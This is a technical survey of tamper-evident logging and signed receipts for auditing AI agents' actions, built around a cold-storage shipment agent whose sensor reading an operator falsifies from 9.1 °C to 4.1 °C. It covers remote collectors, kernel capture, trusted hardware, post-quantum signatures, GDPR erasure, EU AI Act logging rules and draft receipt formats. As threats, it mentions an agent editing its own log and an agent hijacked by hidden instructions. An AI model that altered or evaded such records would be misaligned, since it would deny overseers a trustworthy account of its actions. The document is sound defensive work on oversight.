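Write-once storage accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being overwritten, so an intruder who takes over the host at 06:20 can't change an entry stored at 06:12. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes research systems that send each event to an external device as it happens. These systems need special hardware, which is often unavailable on rented machines, and they slow the host down because it has to wait for each entry to be stored. An operator who owns the device can also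 replace it with another that holds a different history.

A remote collector, a second machine that immediately receives a copy of each log entry, gives similar protection over an ordinary network. It should accept new entries from the host but no commands to delete or change them, and it should have its own passwords. If the operator runs both machines, the collector protects the record from an intruder or the agent, but not from the operator.

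A host that is often offline, such as a computer on a truck, can seal its log entries with Schneier and Kelsey's method of changing keys. In simple versions of this method, deletions from the end of the log can go undetected. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stores a readable authentication tag with every entry, so an intruder can delete the last 50 entries and present the tag on the entry before them as the newest, and the shortened log will still verify.

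### Recording events in the kernel

Zhao and colleagues' own system, Nitro, closes this gap by recording in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A malicious add-on can avoid the harness's log, but it can't do much without system calls. Nitro records 68 kinds of system call using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel without rebuilding it.

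Nitro's intended attacker breaks in, gains administrator rights and then tries to erase the traces. The system calls that made up the break-in are in the log, but many loggers hold entries in a queue before protecting them, and a fast intruder can alter the queue. Nitro protects each entry immediately. For an entry M, it uses the current key K and a secret state S to update a running tag T:

T ← T ⊕ MAC(K, M)

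K ← F(S, 1), then S ← F(S, 0)

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and F is a keyed function whose output looks random. By the time the intruder has administrator rights, Nitro has overwritten the keys for the incriminating entries. Nitro occasionally saves the running tag to disk, masked with F(S, 2), so the intruder can't reuse an old tag. An auditor with the starting key and state can recompute everything and use the saved tags to determine how much of an altered log is still genuine.

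Loggers can also lose entries without any attack, simply because the machine is busy. Zhao and colleagues ran seven deliberately heavy workloads 30 times each:

| Logger | Tamper-evident | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

The third row shows that adding cryptography to a fast logger can cause severe data loss. Nitro avoids most of this loss by keeping a separate key and tag for each processor core and by shrinking the entries. In a simulation of a mail server, its entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard logger. Nitro can still lose 2% of its data under load, so its log may be incomplete.

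Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, Nitro doesn't protect entries made after the takeover or stop an operator who copied the first key. For the shipment, Nitro's record would show that the harness contacted the sensor service at 06:12, but probably not the temperature, because the harness normally decrypts the response itself.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and keeps its memory encrypted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states that a TEE protects the program from the operating system and even from the machine's owner. Intel and ARM make processors with TEEs. In remote attestation, the hardware gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which code is running.

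If the harness ran in a TEE and decrypted the sensor service's answers there, the operator could no longer change 9.1 to 4.1 on the way to the model without changing the harness, and the attestation would reveal that change. The other hardening methods offer little protection against the operator.

Attested code may still be faulty. A harness that mixes up two containers will also do so in a TEE. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE will also run an agent hijacked by hidden instructions. The record can still be incomplete, because the operator can block messages to the TEE or release a container through a second program outside it. Reviewers also have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly broken particular generations of these chips, and some of the attacks require physical access, which an operator with its own machines has.

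| Method | Whom it resists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | An intruder who arrives after the entry | False entries, or an operator who replaces the device |
| Remote collector | The same intruder, and an agent that edits its log | False entries, or an operator who controls both machines |
| Changing keys | An intruder on a host that is often offline | An operator who copied the first key |
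| Kernel capture | Programs that avoid the harness, and an intruder who tries to hide the break-in | Most of the content of encrypted messages, and everything after the takeover |
| Trusted hardware | An intruder, and to some extent the operator | Faulty code, blocked messages and attacks on the chip |

### What outside attestation costs

Outside attestation needn't cause much delay. A signed reading arrives with the answer the agent was already waiting for, and the host can send anchors in the background. Only notarized sessions, which can take seconds, would noticeably slow a busy agent.

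A small deployment also needs little storage, but signatures are about to get much larger. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes. ML-DSA, the main standard designed to withstand quantum computers, needs 4,627 bytes at its highest security level. At that size, signatures for the sensor service's thousand or so readings a week would take less than 5 megabytes. An agent that made a million signed calls a day would need about 4.6 gigabytes a day for the signatures alone.

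Anchoring fees can be as low as a few dollars a day, so most of the cost is probably labour. Someone has to register public keys, notice late anchors and periodically check that old receipts still verify. DigiCert's experience suggests that this work is easy to neglect, even at a company that specialises in it.

Otsuka and colleagues found that nobody had yet established the overhead of verification for whole fleets of agents. They warn that if every agent deals with every other, the number of connections to verify grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. The shipment agent deals with only a handful of firms, so this growth is less of a problem for it than for a large marketplace of agents.

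Getting sources to sign their answers is the hardest requirement to meet. The sensor service has to change its software and guard a private key, mostly for its customers' benefit. A large customer can insist on this, but a small company that uses a public weather service can't. The small company can instead pay for a notary, or rely on the source's unsigned copy and request it from the source after an incident. For some inputs, such as a customs form that a clerk typed in, there may be no outside system to sign them.

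### Privacy and erasure

Outside records can reveal information even if nobody can read their contents. If the sensor service lodged a separate digest for every reading, the recipient could count them and estimate how much medicine the company ships. Otsuka and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness, because they hide what an agent proved but not when or to whom. Enough of these events can reveal what an organisation's agents do. Investigators need to link events across agents and time, which conflicts with the privacy requirement that nobody be able to do so, and Otsuka and colleagues know of no system that meets both needs. The company can reduce the problem by anchoring one root a minute, whether or not anything has happened.

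A log of a container's temperature may also contain personal data, such as the name of the driver who collected the container. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many cases have their data erased, which is difficult if copies or digests are held elsewhere. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, state that a digest of personal data is still personal data, even if it was computed with a secret salt. They also state that technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to delete personal data.

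The guidelines describe several ways to limit what remains on a blockchain:

- The operator can encrypt the data and later destroy the key. The encrypted text stays, and may become readable if someone breaks the algorithm.
- It can publish a salted digest, keep the data elsewhere, and later destroy both the data and the salt. Nobody should then be able to link the digest to the driver.
- It can publish a commitment that reveals nothing about the data, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the operator has deleted the data and the random value used to make the commitment, what remains is useless.

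The EDPB prefers to keep personal data off blockchains, even in hashed form. If a record must be on a blockchain, it should serve only as proof that the data existed. A digest in an insurer's mailbox is easier to manage because the insurer can delete it when asked.

It isn't settled whether a digest is personal data for everyone who holds it. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. An insurer that holds only a salted digest could argue that the same reasoning applies to it. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when hashed data counts as anonymous in light of this ruling.

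Erasure also destroys evidence. Without the salt, reviewers can still verify the rest of the log, but can't prove which driver collected container 117. The company should therefore give each person's entries their own salts and keys, keep them until the deadline for claims has passed, and suspend deletion when an incident occurs. When the company does delete them, it must delete every copy, including any salt it gave to an insurer.

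### Lost values and outages

Deletion can also be accidental. If the sensor service loses its 06:12 answer, the digest at the insurer proves that an answer existed, but not whether it was 9.1 or 4.1. To check a reading years later, reviewers may need the statement, its salt, its inclusion proof, the service's public key and the rules of the format. The simplest precaution is to store these together, with a second copy away from the host.

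The operator also has to decide what the agent does when an outside service is down. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the agent needs answers from two such services, and their outages are independent, it will wait about 17.5 hours a year.

For the shipment agent, the answer should depend on which service has failed:

- If the sensor service is down, the agent should stop, because it has no basis for releasing the medicine. The container can wait with its cooling on, or a person can measure the temperature and sign for the release.
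- If the timestamping authority or the insurer's mailbox is down, the agent can proceed and send its digests later. The compromise window grows, but the sensor service still has its own copy of the reading.

Stopping isn't always the safe choice. An agent that controls the container's cooling unit shouldn't stop because it can't get a timestamp.

A rule that lets the agent proceed during an outage gives a dishonest operator a reason to invent outages. The contract can limit the number of releases during an outage, and reviewers can compare the host's account with the other party's record of its downtime.

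### Stolen keys

A service can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the service's computers may still get the device to sign false readings, but can't take the key and use it later. The service can also use a new key each month and destroy the old one, so a key stolen in March can't be used to forge February's readings.

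When a service discovers that its key has been stolen, it has to publish a notice revoking the key so that others no longer trust it. The notice should give the earliest date the theft could have happened, so that reviewers know which timestamped statements they can still trust. The notice also needs a timestamp. Otherwise the service could wait until an embarrassing reading came to light and then announce an old theft.

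### When the algorithm ages

A forger who can compute a signing key doesn't need to steal it. In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key and sign anything.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit (896-bit) number, which Weis found with the AI model Claude. The number was a public challenge, not anyone's key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The previous record, an 862-bit number, was 16 days old.

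A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum, is much harder to break than an 862-bit key. *New RSA number factored* estimates their strengths at 107 and 74 bits. Each bit of strength doubles the work, so breaking the longer key would take 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as much. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also describes 2048-bit keys as out of reach of ordinary computers.

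Those estimates rely on publicly known methods. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a new development and advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and haven't published the methods.

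The companies didn't name the affected algorithms either. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Almost all signatures now in use rely on one of these, including those on most website certificates, timestamps and blockchain transactions.

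Once someone can compute the sensor service's private key, they can forge old evidence as well as new. They could sign a reading of 4.1 °C dated 4 March 2026, and both it and the genuine signed reading of 9.1 °C would verify.

To prevent this, the holder of the evidence can renew it while the old signature is still secure:

1. Put the signed reading, its timestamp and the certificates needed to check them into one bundle.
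2. Hash the bundle with a strong hash function.
3. Get a new timestamp on that digest, signed with a post-quantum algorithm.
4. Repeat this before the new algorithm becomes weak.

The new timestamp proves that the old signature existed before anyone could forge it, and one timestamp on a Merkle root can renew a million receipts. But renewal after the signature scheme is broken proves only that the bundle existed on the renewal date, when it could already have been a forgery. The new weaknesses are secret, so nobody outside a small group can tell how much time is left. Anyone who may need a 2026 receipt in court should therefore renew it now.

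Evidence that depends only on hash functions, such as a timestamp from Estonia's hash calendar, should last longer. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of these standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, which suggests that SHA-256 is still sound. If so, a digest in the insurer's email archive is as reliable as before.

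Salted digests have the same advantage over some other commitments. The Pedersen commitment, the best-known scheme that hides data even from unlimited computing power, usually relies on elliptic curves. Anyone who broke the curve could commit to 9.1 and later open the commitment as 4.1.

### Which signatures to use now

The official timetable for retiring RSA already looks slow. The security company RSA describes a NIST draft that would deprecate 2048-bit RSA signatures by 2030 and disallow all RSA signatures by 2035. That draft predates the NSA's warning. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that operators of national security systems face a deadline on 1 January under NSA rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

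A longer RSA key may not protect a new receipt scheme, since the public doesn't know how the undisclosed weaknesses depend on key length. ML-DSA is the obvious replacement, but it relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and in November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic and OpenAI say the lattice results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

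The attack doesn't break the standards, as Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). A group of cryptographers reached the same conclusion in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the key sizes in use, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. The attack matters because it means larger keys would add less security than people had believed, and the group expects it to improve.

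The group still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that any method can be replaced quickly. The sensor service could sign each reading with both ML-DSA and its current method, and reviewers would accept the reading only if both signatures verified. Each statement should name its algorithms so that software written in 2026 can identify any replacements.

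### The cheapest adequate arrangement for each threat

The cold-storage company doesn't need all of these measures. What it needs depends on whom it has to guard against.

| Threat | Example | Cheapest adequate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The harness attaches another container's reading | A host log that keeps the original answers, and the sensor service's ordinary copy |
| Intruder on the host | Someone breaks in and changes 9.1 to 4.1 | The same, with a remote collector that has its own passwords |
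| Dishonest operator | A manager changes the reading to hide a reckless release | The service's copy, fixed by hourly digests at the insurer; regular roots of the host log, held by the insurer and the trucking firm; and the trucking firm's own record of orders |

Cryptography guards against deception, so the company doesn't need it to catch honest errors. Comparing the two records every week would reveal the wrong reading, perhaps before the next shipment. If the likely error is a broken thermometer, the company would do better to spend the money on a second thermometer than on cryptography.

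An intruder who arrives after 06:12 can't change the entry already in the collector. One who was there earlier can change the number before the harness logs it, and the collector will then store a false entry. The company can detect this by comparing the entry with the sensor service's copy. Kernel capture would help explain how the intruder got in, but the company doesn't need it to find out that the reading was false.

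The collector gives no protection against a dishonest operator who runs it. The service's hourly digests show that the service didn't change its copy after the loss, and they take up less than a kilobyte a day. The roots of the host log stop the operator from changing the entry back to 9.1 later and blaming the model. The trucking firm's record reveals releases that the log omits.

Signatures on the readings aren't strictly necessary for this review, as long as the insurer gets the service's copy directly from the service. They become necessary if the trucking firm, before moving a container, is to check a reading it received through the operator. Trusted hardware would cost more than any of this and still wouldn't reveal a release that the manager ordered by telephone.

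## Receipt formats and legal record-keeping rules for AI agents

The EU's AI law doesn't require the insurer's digests or the trucking firm's record, so the cold-storage company would have to arrange both by contract. The law does require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Engineers are also drafting formats in which agents' hosts could sign their records, but the law and most of the drafts leave the record with the party that wrote it.

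### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Three provisions deal with logs:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
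| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control | The same |

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Six months is short for a legal dispute. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs got the car's data five years after the crash.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database used, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not explicitly require logs for other systems to contain the input values.

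The article also doesn't mention signatures, digests or any other protection against later changes, and it doesn't call for a second writer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised third parties. A lawyer might argue that this extends to their logs, but the operator isn't an unauthorised third party. None of these articles requires the sensor service to keep its copy of a reading.

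The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Neither annex lists the release of freight, so the shipment agent probably isn't high-risk, and its operator probably wouldn't have to keep a log under these articles.

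Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. In August, *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) listed an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft, the last stage before publication.

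According to Sahu, ISO/IEC 24970 specifies what information a log should hold but does not define a common record format with protection against changes. Sahu also argues that a format only its author can check cannot satisfy either this standard or the EU AI Act. A requirement for outside checking is hard to find in Article 12 of the Act, which an ordinary log file could apparently satisfy.

### SCITT

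The most developed general format is SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea of Certificate Transparency from website certificates to signed statements about anything in a supply chain. Their examples come from software, but the format would also suit a temperature reading:

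1. The sensor service writes a statement and signs it. The signed header names the issuer (the sensor service) and the subject (container 117). The content can be the reading, an encrypted copy or only a digest.
2. The sensor service sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs an append-only log.
3. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. It has to record that policy in the log too.
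4. It adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is there.
5. The sensor service attaches the receipt to the statement. Reviewers who have both public keys can check the two together without contacting anyone.

If the trucking firm registered its own readings under the same subject, reviewers could retrieve everything both firms had registered about container 117. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a shared subject can help ensure completeness, but they acknowledge that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. They advise recipients not to accept a statement without a receipt from a transparency service they trust. If the trucking firm followed this advice, the reading behind each release would be in the log, but the sensor service could still leave out other readings.

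Registration, like a signature, doesn't show that a statement is true. The log may also list statements in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, so a reading from 06:12 can appear after one from 06:20. Recipients also have to choose which transparency services to trust, and receipts would add little if the operator ran the only service.

### Draft formats for agents

SCITT doesn't define what a record of an agent's action should contain. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal from July, counts the lack of a standard, portable audit trail for delegated actions among seven gaps in existing standards. Several authors have tried to fill it with Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless somebody updates them. Four are useful to compare:

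- Agent Action Receipts, Sahu's format, is an individual submission. The August 2026 version expires on 17 February 2027.
- Acta receipts record decisions to allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, submitted the format as an individual. The April text had an expiry date of 27 October, and Sahu cites version 02.
- Agent Audit Trail is a general log format. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, also submitted it as an individual, and the March version had an expiry date of 29 September.
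- AIMS covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permission, with a section on audit. It began as a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. It is the only one of the four that an IETF working group has adopted. By September the group, WIMSE, had replaced the July version with a draft of its own.

In Sahu's and Farley's drafts, a "receipt" is a signed record of an action or decision, whereas in SCITT it is the log's proof of registration.

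| Format | Who signs | Are input values covered? | What must an outsider hold? | What does an omission look like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | The issuer, then the transparency service | If the issuer includes them or their digest | A log entry, if the transparency service is independent | A statement without a receipt, or no trace if the issuer also hides the statement |
| Agent Action Receipts | Software beside the agent that enforces its permissions | Optionally, preferably as digests | Nothing | No trace if nobody recorded the action or if the newest receipts are gone |
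| Acta receipts | The gateway that rules on tool calls | Optionally, as a digest | Nothing, though the issuer may use Rekor | No trace unless the issuer chains its receipts |
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent, optionally | Yes, as a digest of each tool's response | Nothing, though Sharif recommends storing a digest of each session elsewhere | No trace of an unrecorded call, but a session cut short lacks its closing record |
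| AIMS, July version | Not specified | No | Nothing | Not specified |

In the three agent formats that name a signer, the signer is normally software that the operator runs or can control, so signatures in these formats are only host signatures.

Sharif's format is the most useful for checking inputs because it requires a digest of every tool response, which reviewers could check against the sensor service's copy. But the digests are unsalted, so an outsider could guess a short response and confirm the guess by hashing it. Farley's optional commitment mode avoids this by giving each field its own random salt of at least 16 bytes.

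Under Sharif's rules for erasing personal data, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's digest, and software that checks the chain accepts the break. Reviewers can see that a record is missing, but an operator could remove the 9.1 °C reading this way and cite privacy as the reason. Farley recommends that verifiers reject receipts more than 24 hours old by default, to prevent reuse. In the shipment case, the company discovered the spoiled medicine five days after the release, so reviewers would have to turn that default off.

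Sharif also gives a checklist for complying with Article 12, but it doesn't match the article. For example, it refers to paragraphs on recognised standards and six-month retention that Article 12 doesn't contain, so a company shouldn't rely on it. Sharif's advice to keep high-risk logs for 12 months is more useful, and the logs needn't take up much storage. Sharif estimates 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that writes 10,000 records a day.

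The audit section of AIMS covers authority more thoroughly than inputs. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident records that include the agent, the person or system it acted for, the tool, the requested action, the permission decision and the time. They also say that a click on a confirmation button isn't sufficient authorization by itself, and that the agent has to tie the click to a permission from the authorization server, which is the record missing from Zhao's email case. But a log could meet these requirements without containing the temperature. A hash chain on the operator's own disk might also count as tamper-evident, since the draft doesn't require anyone else to hold a digest.

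### One receipt for the shipment agent

Suppose that at 06:13 the agent orders the release of container 117, and the software that enforces its permissions writes a receipt in Sahu's format. In the log it would be a single line. The long digests and keys are shortened here:

```
{"step_id":"release-5521","action_id":"container.release",
 "params":{"answer_digest":"5c0e...","container":"117","tenths_c":41},
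 "success":true,"ts_ms":1772604780000,
 "actor":{"agent":"shipment-agent","user":"night-desk"},
 "prev_hash":"e91b...","public_key":"77d2...","signature":"a04f..."}
```

| Field | Content | How far reviewers can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| step_id | A name for this action. Here it repeats the correlation identifier in the sensor service's answer | It helps to find the matching answer |
| action_id | The kind of action | It is the host's description |
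| params | Details that the company chooses: the container, the temperature in tenths of a degree and a digest of the sensor service's answer | Reviewers can check the temperature and digest against the service's copy |
| success | Whether the action succeeded | The trucking firm's record can confirm it |
| ts_ms | Milliseconds since the start of 1970, here 06:13:00 UTC on 4 March 2026 | It comes from the host's clock |
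| actor | The agent and the user it acted for | The host supplies both names |
| prev_hash | The SHA-256 digest of the line before | It reveals changes by anyone who can't sign new receipts |
| public_key | The key for checking the signature | It is useful only if reviewers got the same key from elsewhere |
| signature | A signature over the first seven fields | It shows that someone with the private key signed them |

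The temperature is a whole number because Sahu advises against decimals. The software signs a canonical form of the first seven fields, but computes prev_hash from the exact bytes of the previous line, including its signature. Reviewers can therefore check the chain without agreeing on a canonical form, but a program that changes the file's spacing will break the chain.

In Sahu's test with two linked receipts, changing the user in the first from "alice" to "mallory" makes the verifier report a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

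In the shipment example, the host changed 9.1 to 4.1 before signing, so the receipt passes every check. Reviewers would hash the sensor service's signed answer of 9.1 and compare the result with answer_digest. If the two match, the receipt is inconsistent, because it combines the digest of a 9.1 °C answer with a temperature of 4.1 °C. If they don't match, the host and the sensor service have different versions of the answer, and reviewers can check which one carries the service's signature. Sahu's format doesn't require the digest, so the company would have to choose to include it.

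Sahu requires verifiers to compare the key inside the receipt with one obtained separately. Farley forbids them to rely on the embedded key alone, and considers a signature checked only against that key worse than no signature because it gives false assurance. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem.

All three drafts that define signatures use elliptic curves by default, which is a concern after December's warnings about them. Farley recommends ML-DSA for new deployments, and Sahu allows a second signature with another algorithm. Sharif's March version specifies only an elliptic-curve method.

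### Offline checks or an outside log

Sahu designed the required checks to work without outside parties. Some agents run on networks without internet access, so their hosts can't register anything with an outside log. Auditors in a dispute may also have no reason to trust the company that runs the log. With a self-contained format, auditors need only the records and a public key, and they can still check the records after every service involved has closed.

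The argument for registration is that the host can rewrite a self-contained log. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), another individual draft, therefore accepts only signatures and outside anchors as support for a claim against the system that wrote the record. Sahu agrees that detecting the removal of the newest receipts requires something outside the log, at minimum a signed note identifying the chain and giving its receipt count and latest digest.

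Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering statements with a transparency service could reveal the order of events, even if the service holds only digests. A service whose signing key has been stolen may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. An honest issuer that registered a statement after that point would need to register it again, so it should keep its own copies and perhaps use two services.

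The two designs are compatible, as Sahu acknowledges. Reviewers can check a SCITT receipt offline too, and only registration needs a connection. A computer on a truck could build a chain in Sahu's format while out of range and register the latest digest when it reconnected. Its compromise window would be the time it spent offline. The dispute is mainly about whether a log that no outsider has seen should meet the standard. Such a log seems acceptable for a company's internal checks, but not when the company itself is under suspicion.

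Clifford suggests that software that grades a record should report how many of its checks a reader can verify from the record and how many depend on unverified information from the system. For example, a reader can verify that a digest matches the entries it covers, but not that an approver's name came from a real login.

A second party's records could confirm some claims for which the AI system is the only source. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closest to including such records. In its design, the user's software, the agent and each outside tool write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, after the request has passed through agents run by a booking agency and an airline. With a record from each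 party, the user could find out which agent was at fault.

The design makes outside logging optional, and in one version each agent's operator stores that agent's records. It is also an individual submission. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject, but the IETF declined in July.

A sensor service can sign its own records without waiting for that work. Farley describes a device for refrigerated shipments that has a thermometer, a satellite positioning receiver, motion and light sensors, and a secure chip. The device issues receipts in the same format used by the gateway that allows or denies an agent's tool calls. If the sensor service owned such a device and kept its signing key in the chip, the shipment company couldn't sign a reading of 4.1 °C in the service's name.
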